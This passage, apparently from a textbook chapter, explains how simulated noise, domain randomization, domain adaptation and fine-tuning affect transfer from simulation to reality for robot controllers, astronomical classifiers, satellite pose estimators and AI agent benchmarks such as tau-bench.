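Researchers can also use simulations to check whether a detail of the noise matters before anyone collects labelled real data. They could train one network with the detail and another without it, then test both on simulated images that include it. Mergaert and colleagues' network trained without dark counts would probably have failed on simulated images with dark counts too. This test works only for details that researchers know about and can simulate, so it would not reveal an unknown type of glitch.

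## Should a robot's simulator match real noise or exceed it?

The classifiers discussed so far judge each input separately, so misclassifying one galaxy has no effect on the next image. A robot's controller, however, turns sensor readings into motor commands, and every command changes what the sensors record next. *Physical AI* describes this as a closed loop. If the robot turns too far, it faces a different part of the room, possibly one it never encountered in training.

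The loop can make errors grow or shrink. Suppose a robot's heading error after k turns is eₖ, each turn adds a random error ξₖ with a standard deviation of 2°, and the robot corrects a fraction g of its heading error every time:

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − g)eₖ + ξₖ

With no correction (g = 0), heading errors accumulate to a standard deviation of 14° after 50 turns. If the robot corrects half the error at each turn, the standard deviation stays at about 2.3°. A constant error of 1° per turn, perhaps from a slightly weak motor, adds up to 50° without correction but levels off at 2° with it.

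How much noise a controller can tolerate depends on its strategy, and the simulator's noise influences which strategy it learns. Roboticists have proposed either reproducing the noise level measured on the real robot or varying the simulator more widely than reality varies, so that the real robot's conditions fall within the simulated range.

### Thirty evolved controllers

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) compared three noise levels. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects and measure light. Their simulator consisted of equations for the wheels and sensors, with constants fitted to measurements of the real robot.

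The controllers were small neural networks that the team developed by artificial evolution. A program tested networks in simulation, then combined and randomly altered the more successful ones to produce new networks. Each run started with 64 random networks and included 1,000 tests, with two 20-second trials per test.

In one task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task, the team did five runs without noise, five with roughly Gaussian noise at the level measured on the robot, and five with double that standard deviation. They then loaded the resulting controllers onto the real robot and gave each one two scores out of 10, one for its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely its real behaviour matched. The table shows the averages.

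| Task | Simulated noise | Behaviour in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The simulator with measured noise most closely matched the real robot's behavior in both tasks. Controllers from the noiseless simulator generally moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, while those from the double-noise simulator were usually steadier or slower to respond.

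One controller from a noiseless run always turned by exactly 90°. A noiseless simulator always responds the same way in the same situation, so this controller could circle the arena indefinitely and score well. It was effectively blind on one side, but this did no harm while it kept to its route. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90°, so it drifted off the route and hit objects.

Another controller needed the excess noise to move. This light seeker used one sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive their wheels. In the double-noise simulator, random fluctuations often pushed both signals over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward. This rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed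 into the rear wall. The controller's match score was 2, the lowest of all 30.

Doubling the noise can have a large effect. Suppose each signal is two standard deviations of the real noise below the threshold, and the controller reads its sensors ten times a second. Both signals would exceed the threshold at the same time about once every 200 seconds with real noise, and about once every four seconds with double noise.

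With only five runs per condition, chance could explain the differences within either task. Randomly reassigning the match scores between two noise levels would give a difference at least as large as the reported one in 12% to 22% of cases, depending on the comparison. With the two tasks combined, this falls to about 2%, both for measured noise versus none and for measured noise versus double. Bias is a bigger worry than chance because the researchers scored the controllers themselves. They considered an objective measure but could not work out what it would be.

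A controller can also behave the same in simulation and reality without behaving well. One light seeker showed no difference that the researchers could see, but scored only 5 for its behaviour. On average, measured noise also gave the best behaviour, but Jakobi and colleagues think this is probably a coincidence. They suggest that without noise, a fragile strategy could do very well in two lucky trials, while with double noise, the same network could get very different scores on repeated tests. Either problem would make good controllers harder to select, and running more trials per test would reduce both.

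The simulator matched only the level of the real noise. It left out differences between individual sensors and the detailed shape of their error distributions, the kind of structure that mattered for the single-photon camera in dim light. For these simple tasks, the right noise level was apparently enough for a fairly close match.

### Varying the simulator between trials

Jakobi (1997) argued in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that the 1995 experiment had added extra noise in the wrong way. The double noise was present at the same level in every trial, so a controller could rely on it like any other regular feature of the simulator. He proposed varying the simulator, including its noise level, between trials so that no unrealistic feature stays constant.

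His method divides a simulator into two parts. One contains the interactions the task requires, such as how the infrared sensors respond to a wall. A rough model of these is enough, but its settings should vary between trials by about as much as the model could be wrong. The other part contains everything the simulator has to include that has no basis in reality. It should vary so much that no controller that relies on it can score well consistently.

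Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. His simulator took only about 300 lines of code and did not contain a junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze had an opening. The simulator therefore gave maximum sensor readings for that stretch of wall in some trials and low or random readings in others, so controllers had to ignore it. Corridor width also varied from 13 to 23 cm.

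The real robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridors. The narrowest real corridor was 11 cm wide, so the controller worked slightly outside the range of widths it had trained on.

A second robot, a camera hanging from a motorized frame, had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square under lamps that flashed at different rates. The simulator used 16 levels of grey and specified only that the black walls had levels from 0 to 13 and the white shapes 14 or 15. It did not model the lamps. Within these ranges, the levels varied over time in some simulated trials, varied with the robot's direction in others, and stayed constant in the rest. The robot reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. Earlier controllers evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable under restricted lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

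These results show that a crude simulator can be enough, but they don't show that varying it is better than matching measured noise. Jakobi tested one controller for each task and did not evolve others with measured noise and fixed settings for comparison. The type of network used in earlier experiments on the second robot never evolved to perform reliably in the varied simulator, so he had to replace it. Variation can therefore make reliable controllers harder to evolve, and some of the improvement over the earlier controllers may have come from the new network.

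The disagreement with the 1995 paper is also smaller than it first appears, because the random sensor errors within each trial of the maze simulator were close to the level on the real robot. Jakobi added uncertainty about the simulator's other settings. In the heading example, this would be like giving the robot a different constant turning error in each trial, rather than increasing the random error in every turn. The robot can handle errors that differ between trials in this way only by correcting its heading.

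### Domain randomization with cameras

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to deep networks in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Their network estimated the position of an object on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, the simulator changed the lights, moved the camera slightly, and added up to ten distractor objects. It covered every surface with a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, so the images did not look like photographs. It also varied the type and amount of image noise.

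On 480 real images of eight simple shapes, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The network was still accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up the target in 38 of 40 trials. It was trained without any real images of the task, and in most cases, starting from random weights worked as well as starting from a network pretrained on real photographs.

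The team then removed parts of the randomization. The table gives the average error on real images, in centimetres, for networks trained on 20,000 simulated images.

| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera position | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

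Leaving out the noise barely changed accuracy, although the team found that a little noise made training more reliable. Training without distractors quadrupled the error when real distractors were present. The merger classifiers trained without neighbouring galaxies failed similarly. The small effect of noise is less surprising here than it would be for a faint galaxy, because an object on a table about a metre from the camera is easy to see.

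However, the network is closer to a classifier than to a controller. It estimated the object's position, and ordinary planning software then computed how to reach for it. The grasping trials therefore provide little evidence about errors that build up over many decisions.

### What to randomize and what to match

Tobin and colleagues showed that realistic images are not necessary for a useful result. Alghonaim and Johns (2020) found in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* that realism can still improve the result. They trained networks to estimate the position and orientation of four simple shapes, using images at eight levels of rendering quality. Every level included random camera positions and small random colour changes, and all but the lowest, which had no lights, also included random lights.

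Accuracy on real images improved at every step. The average position error across the image fell from 4.4 cm at the lowest quality to 0.5 cm at the highest, and the orientation error fell from 13° to 3°. Adding directional lights reduced the position error to 1.4 cm, which was most of the improvement. Better shadows and smoother edges reduced it further. The last step added dithering, a type of noise that hides bands of colour, and reduced the error from 0.61 to 0.53 cm. That difference is small compared with the spread of the errors, and the study used the same random seed throughout, so the result is weak evidence that noise helped.

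In this first experiment, Alghonaim and Johns knew the colours of the object and background in advance, and the real images contained no distractors. In a second, they used real images with unfamiliar backgrounds and clutter. Random textures and random distractors each reduced the error, and combining them gave the best results. Distractors mattered more for estimating position. Networks trained with real photographs as backgrounds were among the worst, along with those trained on plain coloured backgrounds.

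The two experiments suggest matching what engineers can measure and randomizing what they can't know in advance. Alghonaim and Johns did both, varying the target's colour by only 10% around its estimated real value but varying the background freely. High-quality rendering took 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 8 for the lowest quality. When time limited the number of images, making a quarter of them high-quality reduced the real-world error considerably, and increasing the share further had no consistent effect.

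### What the theory guarantees

Training across many inaccurate simulators can prepare a controller for a real robot only under certain conditions. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a set of sufficient conditions. It models the simulator as M environments with different settings, such as friction. Each environment specifies the probability of every next state, given the current state and action. Each training episode uses one environment, chosen at random, for all H steps. Training aims to find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average reward across the environments.

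They then compare this policy with the best possible policy for the real environment:

shortfall = best possible real reward − real reward of the trained policy

Chen and colleagues call this the sim-to-real gap, but it differs from the gap G used earlier because both of its terms measure performance in reality. Their two main assumptions are that the real environment belongs to the simulated collection and that the robot can always recover, meaning that some policy takes it from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. A robot that can fall and break violates the second assumption. Without that assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, so the robot may lose a fixed share of the possible reward however long it runs.

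Suppose the real environment is one of M equally likely environments, and some policy has a shortfall of at most C in each of them. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls across all M environments add up to at most M × C. No shortfall can be negative, so its shortfall in the real environment is at most M × C.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. If the environments are different enough to tell apart, the policy can first try actions whose results distinguish them, then act in the best way for the environment it has identified. The shortfall then grows only as a power of log H. If some environments are nearly identical, Chen and colleagues obtain a bound proportional to

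D√(M³H log(MH))

Ignoring the logarithm, an episode 100 times as long has a total shortfall at most 10 times as large, so the shortfall per step falls towards zero as episodes get longer. They also prove that no policy can guarantee a shortfall that grows more slowly than √H when the environments may be hard to tell apart.

Identifying the environment requires memory. Suppose a robot chooses between two commands at each step, and which one earns a point depends on which of two equally likely environments it is in. If the current state doesn't reveal the environment, a policy without memory earns half the available points on average, so it loses 500 over 1,000 steps. A policy with memory can try one command, see whether it earns a point, and choose correctly from then on, so it loses only half a point on average. Physical AI gives a more practical example, in which a robot learns how an object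 responds to force by giving it a small push. A classifier that receives a single image cannot test its surroundings in this way.

Settings such as friction vary continuously, so a random sample of simulated environments will not include the real one exactly. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace M with 1/ν, where ν is the probability that a random simulated environment is close to the real one. They also require the trained policy to earn similar rewards in environments that are close to each other.

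This bound gives a reason not to widen every range just to be safe. If engineers double the ranges of ten independent settings, the share of simulated environments near the real one falls by a factor of about 1,000, and the main term of the bound rises by at least the same factor if nothing else improves. The actual loss may rise much less, because this is only an upper bound. But a policy can have the best average reward and still do badly in rare environments, and widening the ranges can make the real environment rare.

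The theorems also assume that training finds the best policy on average, which training a deep network does not guarantee. The assumption that reality lies within the collection is even harder to check. It concerns both which features vary and how much. Widening the range of image noise, for example, would not have added distractors to the simulated table.

### When noise hides what the controller needs

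An assembly experiment shows that training with large errors can fail even when the errors vary between trials and the controller has memory. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that inserts a peg into a hole, fits a gear between others, or screws on a nut. The gap around the peg is only 0.114 mm, but the robot receives an inaccurate estimate of the hole's position.

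At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random error in the hole's estimated position and keeps it fixed. With a standard deviation of 5 mm in each direction, the estimate is typically about 6 mm to one side of the hole. The robot measures its own movements relative to this estimate, so the same error affects where the hole appears to be and where the arm goes. Until the arm touches something, its position readings are the same for every combination of true hole position and error that gives the same estimate.

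The table gives simulated success rates for a test error with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The standard controller uses position readings and a simple force signal. The camera controller also uses two cameras and a more detailed force signal, and it learned from demonstrations that compensate for the error.

| Controller | Standard deviation of error in training | Peg | Gear | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
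| Standard | 1 mm | 31.8% | 49.9% | 60.4% |
| Standard | 5 mm | 29.9% | 77.9% | 73.0% |
| Standard | Varied from 0 to 5 mm | 31.6% | 74.2% | 67.6% |
| Camera | Varied from 0 to 5 mm | 96.6% | 98.2% | 96.5% |

Training the standard controller with larger errors helped with the gear and the nut but not the peg. When the estimate was exact, the peg controller trained at 5 mm succeeded in 84.1% of trials, compared with 98.7% for the one trained at 1 mm. Varying the standard deviation between episodes gave no clear advantage over keeping it at 5 mm. The error changed from one episode to the next in both cases, so this comparison does not test Jakobi's objection to constant noise.

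The standard controller had a form of memory, but its readings before contact contained no information that could separate the position error from the true position. Retraining alone couldn't supply that information, but cameras could, because they show the peg and the hole before the two touch.

Adding cameras was not enough either. Chang and colleagues trained the same camera network to imitate three sets of successful peg insertions. The network succeeded in only 31.5% of trials at 5 mm when the demonstrations came from the standard controller working with inaccurate estimates, compared with 88.7% when they came from a simulated teacher with access to the error. The first network received images of the hole but had not learned from its demonstrations how to correct its movements.

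The third set required no such teacher. The team recorded the standard controller working with the correct position, then invented a position error for each recording. They changed the recorded positions and commands so that the same physical movement would be correct under that error. The images needed no changes because the actual positions of the arm and hole were the same. Training on these altered recordings gave 95.8% success with a 5 mm error. Success fell only to 84.2% at 10 mm, well beyond the errors used in training.

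The camera controller also did better on a real arm. With no training on real data, it succeeded in 83.3% of trials across the three tasks at the 5 mm setting, compared with 34.4% for the best controller without cameras. It averaged about 97% in simulation at that setting, so the sim-to-real gap was roughly 14 percentage points.

The training errors were well above the roughly 2.5 mm that the team measured on their own equipment after camera calibration. This extra variation barely affected the camera controller, which still inserted the peg in 98.3% of simulated trials when the estimate was exact. After training at 5 mm, the standard controller's success rate on the same test fell by nearly 15 percentage points. Whether a simulator can safely exceed the real error therefore depends partly on whether the controller can detect the error and has learned to correct it.

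## What helps when a realistic noise model is not enough?

A spacecraft approaching a satellite has to estimate the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. Few labelled images from orbit exist, so engineers train the estimator on simulated ones. SPEED+, a public benchmark for this task, contains about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite and about 9,500 real photographs of a mockup. Diffuse light simulates sunlight reflected from the Earth in 6,740 of the photographs, and a lamp simulates direct sunlight in the other 2,791.

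*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) trained a simple network on 28,000 of the synthetic images. The SPEED+ simulator shades surfaces with a fast approximate formula, so its images lack the sharp highlights on foil, hard shadows and saturated pixels of real photographs. To compensate, Dolgov randomly changed the brightness and contrast of the training images, added soft glare, blur and Gaussian noise, and erased small patches. He did not fit these effects to the real photographs, so the experiment tests a plausible guess at the noise rather than matched noise.

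The network had already learned general visual features from everyday photographs. Dolgov trained either new output layers alone or those layers and the last stage of the original network. The table gives the average orientation error over three training runs, compared with about 126° for guessing.

| Layers trained | Added effects | Synthetic images | Real, diffuse light | Real, harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
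| Output only | No | 60° | 101° | 115° |
| Output only | Yes | 68° | 98° | 107° |
| Output and last stage | No | 18° | 67° | 88° |
| Output and last stage | Yes | 18° | 57° | 84° |

With the last stage retrained, the added effects reduced the error under diffuse light by about 10° in every run. Under harsh light, the change ranged from 7° worse to 15° better, so three runs are too few to tell whether the effects helped. Dolgov's explanation is that the effects vary brightness smoothly, as diffuse light does, and don't reproduce hard highlights and shadows. This explanation is incomplete, because the effects helped more under harsh light when only the output layers were trainable.

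Dolgov also retrained the network without the blur and noise. The error under diffuse light rose in all three runs, by up to 6°, but most of this increase disappeared when Dolgov left out the glare too. Under harsh light, the error changed by up to 11°, but repeating one of the original runs on different hardware changed it by 8°. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether simulated noise helps under harsh light.

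Retraining the last stage helped much more than any added effect. By contrast, giving the output layers seven times as many images and richer features cut the error on synthetic images from 95° to 59°, but on real harsh-light images only from 117° to 114°.

### Margins of error that fail on real images

Dolgov gave each estimate a margin of error using split conformal prediction. This method ranks the network's errors on 1,000 labelled synthetic images held out of training and uses the 901st smallest as the margin. The true orientation should then lie within the margin of the estimate at least 90% of the time. This works for any network, but only if new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

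For the network with a retrained last stage and no added effects, the margin was 26° to 31°, depending on the run. The true orientation fell within it in 89% to 90% of new synthetic images, but in only 21% to 27% of real images under diffuse light and 9% to 13% under harsh light. Training with the added effects raised the figures for real images to 33–38% under diffuse light and 13–15% under harsh light. The margin is the same for every image, so it does not show which estimates are badly wrong.

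Recalibrating on labelled real images would restore the 90% coverage, but the margin would be too wide to use. Under harsh light, it would have to be about 160°. A margin of α radians includes a fraction (α − sin α)/π of all possible orientations, which is 78% at 160° and less than 1% at 30°. High coverage is therefore not enough. For example, the networks with only their output layers trained had 53% to 71% coverage under harsh light, but their margins were 124° to 138°.

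These results come from one deliberately basic estimator. Dolgov notes that the reference method for SPEED+ closes far more of the gap.

### Domain adaptation with unlabelled real data

Domain adaptation can use unlabelled real images. A simple version changes only a network's normalization layers, which subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. Dolgov replaced the stored averages and standard deviations in the last stage with ones computed from unlabelled real images. The average error fell by 5° under diffuse light and 9° under harsh light, but coverage rose only to 24–40% and 11–20%, respectively.

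Other methods align the features during training. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far apart the simulated and real features are:

MMD² = E[k(f_S, f_S′)] + E[k(f_T, f_T′)] − 2E[k(f_S, f_T)]

with k(f, f′) = exp(−‖f − f′‖²/2σ²)

f_S and f_S′ are the feature lists of two random simulated images, f_T and f_T′ are those of two random real images, and E is an average over such pairs. The kernel k measures the similarity of two feature lists, falling from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The formula compares similarity within each domain with similarity between the domains.

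MMD is the distance between the two domains' averages over a much larger set of features than the original ones, defined implicitly by the kernel. It can therefore detect differences between distributions whose ordinary averages agree. Suppose a feature is always 0 in simulation but equally often −1 and +1 in reality. Its average is 0 in both domains, but the MMD is positive. With σ = 1, the three expectations in the formula are 1, 0.568 and 0.607, so MMD² is 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35.

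Each training step computes the features for a batch of labelled simulated images and a batch of unlabelled real ones. It then adjusts the network to reduce

L = L_class + c × MMD²

where L_class is the classification error on the simulated images and c sets the strength of the alignment.

A second approach replaces the formula with a domain classifier, a small network that tries to tell simulated features from real ones. Training works as follows:

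1. The feature layers process simulated and real images.
2. The label predictor classifies the simulated images, which gives L_class.
3. The domain classifier labels every image as simulated or real, which gives an error L_domain.
4. The domain classifier changes to reduce L_domain, while the feature layers change to reduce L_class − c × L_domain.

The minus sign trains the feature layers to remove whatever information the domain classifier uses, ideally until its accuracy is no better than chance. Both methods are meant to reduce the divergence d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, measured on the learned features instead of the images.

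### What adaptation did for merger classifiers

*DeepMerge II* (Ćiprijanović, Kafkes et al., 2021) tested both methods on galaxy mergers. The first test repeated the earlier DeepMerge comparison, with clean simulated images as the source and noisy ones as the target. The second used simulated nearby galaxies with Sloan-like blur and noise as the source and real Sloan images as the target. The table gives results for the smaller of the paper's two networks.

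| Source and target | Adaptation | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to noisy simulation | None | 85% | 58% | 0.74 |
| Clean to noisy simulation | MMD | 87% | 77% | 0.85 |
| Clean to noisy simulation | Domain classifier | 87% | 79% | 0.87 |
| Simulation to real Sloan | None | 92% | 50% | 0.58 |
| Simulation to real Sloan | MMD | 94% | 53% | 0.60 |
| Simulation to real Sloan | MMD, pretrained network | 83% | 69% | 0.76 |

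When only the noise differed, training against a domain classifier raised target accuracy by 21 points without any labels for the noisy images. The original DeepMerge network scored 76% after training on noisy images with labels, so adaptation may have recovered nearly everything that labels would have provided. (The comparison is not exact, because the newer images have an extra colour band.)

Part of this gain probably came from a better cut-off. Without adaptation, the network found only 8% of the mergers in noisy images, but it still ranked galaxies much better than chance, with an AUC of 0.74. The increase in AUC to 0.87 better measures what adaptation added.

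Transfer to real galaxies was harder. MMD alone gained three points, and training against a domain classifier did no better than guessing. Ćiprijanović and colleagues succeeded only when they started from a network adapted in the clean-to-noisy test and applied MMD. They did not report results for the pretrained network without MMD, so the separate contributions of pretraining and MMD are unknown.

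The real mergers also looked different from the simulated ones. Most of the Sloan post-mergers had two bright cores, while many simulated ones had settled into a smoother shape. The team had only 44 simulated post-mergers and 310 real ones, and made 3,000 images from each set by rotating, flipping and zooming. The 69% accuracy therefore depends on few independent galaxies. The team also needed labels to discover that the first attempts had failed, which would be a problem in a survey without them.

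### Fine-tuning with a few real labels

A modest number of real labels can help more than alignment. For LenNet, the gravitational-lens finder, 200 real examples recovered most of the lost performance. Gupta and Muthukrishna (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Transient Classification*, measured how the benefit depends on the number of labels. Transients are objects that brighten and fade, such as supernovae, and the network classifies them from repeated brightness measurements. The procedure has four steps:

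1. Train the network to sort simulated transients into 12 classes.
2. Replace its output layer with a new one for the three supernova classes in the real data.
3. Freeze every other layer, leaving only about 300 adjustable numbers.
4. Train the new layer on 80% of the available real labels, using the other 20% to decide when to stop.

With 25% of the real labelled data, the fine-tuned network matched one trained from scratch on real data. With 5%, it reached 90% of that network's AUC. Guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5, so the 90% overstates the improvement over guessing. If training from scratch gives 0.85, for example, 90% of that is about 0.77, which is roughly three-quarters of the improvement. Results also varied widely between runs when labels were few, partly because there was little data for deciding when to stop training.

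In a follow-up study, *Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series* (Gupta, Muthukrishna and Audenaert, 2025), pretraining on simulations from two surveys and fine-tuning on 512 real transients gave an AUC of 0.88. Training from scratch gave 0.64 with 512 real transients and 0.85 with the full set of real labels.

The J-PAS classifier of stars, galaxies and quasars needed real labels even though its simulated noise was based on measured uncertainties in each colour band. López-Cano and colleagues report that small errors remain in certain bands and that the real measurements have gaps that the simulated ones lack. Their remedy, which they call semi-supervised domain adaptation, resembles fine-tuning but retrains the opposite end of the network from Gupta and Muthukrishna's method. It keeps the final layers, which separate the classes, fixed and retrains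 the earlier layers on about 15,000 labelled real objects to produce features the final layers can classify correctly.

This choice suits the problem because the J-PAS classes are the same in simulation and reality, so the network can keep the class boundaries it learned from 1.5 million simulated objects. The transient network needed a new output layer because it had to distinguish a different set of classes.

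The table gives results on 14,777 real objects kept out of training. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the four classes, with equal weight for each.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for distant quasars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 91.7% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Real only | 95.0% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Simulated, then real | 95.2% | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Training on the 15,000 real objects alone worked better than training on the simulated data alone, but combining them worked best, especially for rare distant quasars. The simulation-trained network misclassified 1.2% of simulated stars as distant quasars, but 9.2% of real ones. Retraining reduced the rate for real stars to 0.9%. Since stars greatly outnumber distant quasars, such mistakes would waste much of the telescope time set aside for following up quasar candidates. However, the retrained network found about 6% fewer of the distant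 quasars.

The simulation-trained network was about as well calibrated on real objects as on simulated ones, whereas calibration collapsed on SPEED+. The average difference between the network's confidence and its actual accuracy was 4.7 percentage points on simulated objects and 4.5 on real ones. These averages cover all objects, so they could hide poor calibration for the rare distant quasars.

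### Why alignment can fail

Alignment can do harm when the classes occur in different proportions. Suppose adaptation makes the simulated and real features indistinguishable. A classifier using those features must then label the same share q of images as mergers in both domains. If the true share in simulation is π_S, the classifier makes mistakes on at least |q − π_S| of the simulated images, since otherwise its total would be closer to the truth. Similarly, it makes mistakes on at least |q − π_T| of the real images. Adding these gives

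ε_S + ε_T ≥ |π_S − π_T|

If mergers make up 50% of the simulated images and 5% of the real ones, the classifier's error rates on the two sets must add up to at least 45%. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of simulated images would be wrong on at least 40% of real ones. The DeepMerge II tests avoided this problem by using equal numbers of real mergers and non-mergers, which required knowing the labels.

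Even with equal proportions, alignment can match the wrong classes, because MMD and the domain classifier compare whole collections of features without using class labels for the real images. *From Simulations to Surveys* points out that simulated spirals could end up matched to real ellipticals, and it tries to prevent this with an extra penalty on the worst-matched features. Accuracy on real Sloan galaxies rose from 47% to 87%, and the AUC of a test for telling the domains apart fell to about 0.51, close to chance. But macro-F1 was only 0.63, which indicates poor results on at least one rarer class. Accuracy was still high because spirals dominated the sample.

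Alignment also can't correct for a difference in how inputs relate to labels. If a reading of 10 means a mass of 10 in simulation but 11 in reality, the inputs can match perfectly while every estimate is wrong. *The Importance of Being Adaptable* shows a subtler case, in which networks estimated the mass of a galaxy cluster from the temperature and distribution of the cluster's hot gas. The networks were trained on clusters from the Magneticum simulation, and a second simulation, IllustrisTNG, stood in for real data.

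The study compared the networks with a standard formula in which cluster mass is proportional to a power of Y_X, the gas mass multiplied by the temperature. The table gives the scatter in the mass estimates.

| Method | Magneticum | IllustrisTNG |
|---|---|---|
| Y_X formula | 7.38% | 5.39% |
| Ordinary network | 6.10% | 7.45% |
| Network trained with extra variation | 7.83% | 8.39% |
| Adapted network | 7.67% | 7.59% |

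The ordinary network had 17% less scatter than the formula on Magneticum but about 40% more on IllustrisTNG, although the network's own scatter rose by only 22%. The formula had an advantage because the researchers fitted it separately to each simulation using the true masses. Astronomers can do something similar with real clusters by measuring some of their masses from how the clusters' gravity bends light. The comparison therefore shows the value of calibrating on the target data as well as the weakness of the network.

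The adapted network compressed each cluster's data into three numbers and learned to reconstruct the data of both simulations from them. This aligned the two sets of clusters, but the scatter on IllustrisTNG was no lower than for the ordinary network. This is probably because the relation between gas and mass differs between the two simulations. In Magneticum, when the gas mass gives too high an estimate of cluster mass, the temperature tends to give one that is too low, so combining them cancels some of the error. In IllustrisTNG, the two errors tend to have the same sign, and a network can't learn this difference by aligning the inputs.

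In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the term for this problem is λ, the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Alignment reduces the divergence term d, but it can leave λ unchanged or raise it by mixing up the classes.

Gupta and colleagues found a related trade-off when they aligned simulations of two sky surveys. Training against a domain classifier lowered the AUC after fine-tuning on 512 real transients from 0.88 to 0.84. But the same alignment cut the mean squared error of distance estimates from 0.104 to 0.074 for simulated objects from a survey whose distances were not in the training data. A method that pulled together objects of the same class from both surveys did equally well on the distances and did not lower the fine-tuned AUC. It needs class labels in both domains, which were available because both surveys were simulated.

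### Testing on held-out real data

A fair test needs labelled real objects that were not used for training, adaptation or choosing settings. López-Cano and colleagues used 30% of their real objects for training, 30% for choosing between models and 40% for the final test. Their simulated data came from the spectra of real objects, so they also removed any simulated version of a test object from the training data.

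Separate scores for each instrument or lighting condition can reveal failures that an average hides. On SPEED+, the added effects reduced the average orientation error over all the real photographs by about 8° after the last stage was retrained. Nearly nine-tenths of that improvement comes from the diffuse-light images, which are more numerous. An engineer who saw only the average might trust the network in direct sunlight, where the benefit is unproven.

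Results also need to be reported separately for different signal-to-noise ratios, or for different distances or brightnesses where these affect the ratio. Under harsh light, the true position fell within Dolgov's margin of error for 58% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 0.1% of the farthest fifth. Each group needs about 250 labelled examples to measure an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Two instruments with four signal-to-noise ranges each would therefore need about 2,000, and more if some classes are rare.

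Accuracy on real data matters more than the size of the gap between synthetic and real results. When Dolgov trained only the output layers, the added effects narrowed the gap between synthetic and harsh-light errors by 15°, but half of that came from larger errors on synthetic images. Useful comparisons include a network trained only on the available real labels and, where one exists, a simple formula calibrated on the same labels.

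Classifiers are hardest to test on faint objects because few of those objects have labels. The real transients in Gupta and Muthukrishna's study came from a survey that classifies only those brighter than magnitude 18.5, so the results provide little evidence about performance on fainter ones. Researchers can make a harder test by dimming well-labelled bright objects and adding recorded noise. That would measure how well a network classifies weaker signals, but not whether faint objects differ from bright ones in other ways.

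## What corresponds to observational noise in a simulated environment for AI agents?

An AI agent observes mostly text: the messages a user writes and the results its tools return. Its counterpart to a noisy image is a vague request, a misspelt name or a tool result with missing fields. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, shows how developers simulate these observations. It has five parts, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026):

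- The task is a written description of what a customer wants, such as returning a delivered order.
- The database holds the records of a shop or an airline.
- The tools are functions that let the agent read and change those records, within a written policy.
- The user simulator is a language model that receives the task and plays the customer.
- The checker gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly and the agent's replies contain all the required information. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

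Developers can use such an environment to test an agent, or to train one by adjusting it to earn more reward.

In the earlier equation, x = A(s, z) + n, the signal s is the customer's goal and the state of the records, because together they determine the correct actions. The customer's wording and mood are nuisance factors. The observation model is the user simulator and the code that returns tool results.

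A user simulator already adds random variation, since a language model words the same request differently each time. But by default, neither the level nor the structure of that variation is based on measurements of real customers, so it is not matched noise.

### Four kinds of mismatch

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, proposes sorting such mismatches for AI agents the way robotics already does. It treats the agent's work as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The paper defines the gap as the same difference in scores as G and traces it to four parts of the process. The table gives one example for each part.

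| Part | In robotics | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Real sensors are noisier than simulated ones | Users write in Chinese, but the tools expect English |
| Action | A motor does not move exactly as commanded | A second tool has the same name as the right one, but empty parameter descriptions |
| Transition | The simulator has the wrong friction | The first call to a tool times out, and the agent has to try again |
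| Reward | The simulated reward omits part of the real goal | The simulation rewards only accuracy, but a real tool also charges a hidden fee |

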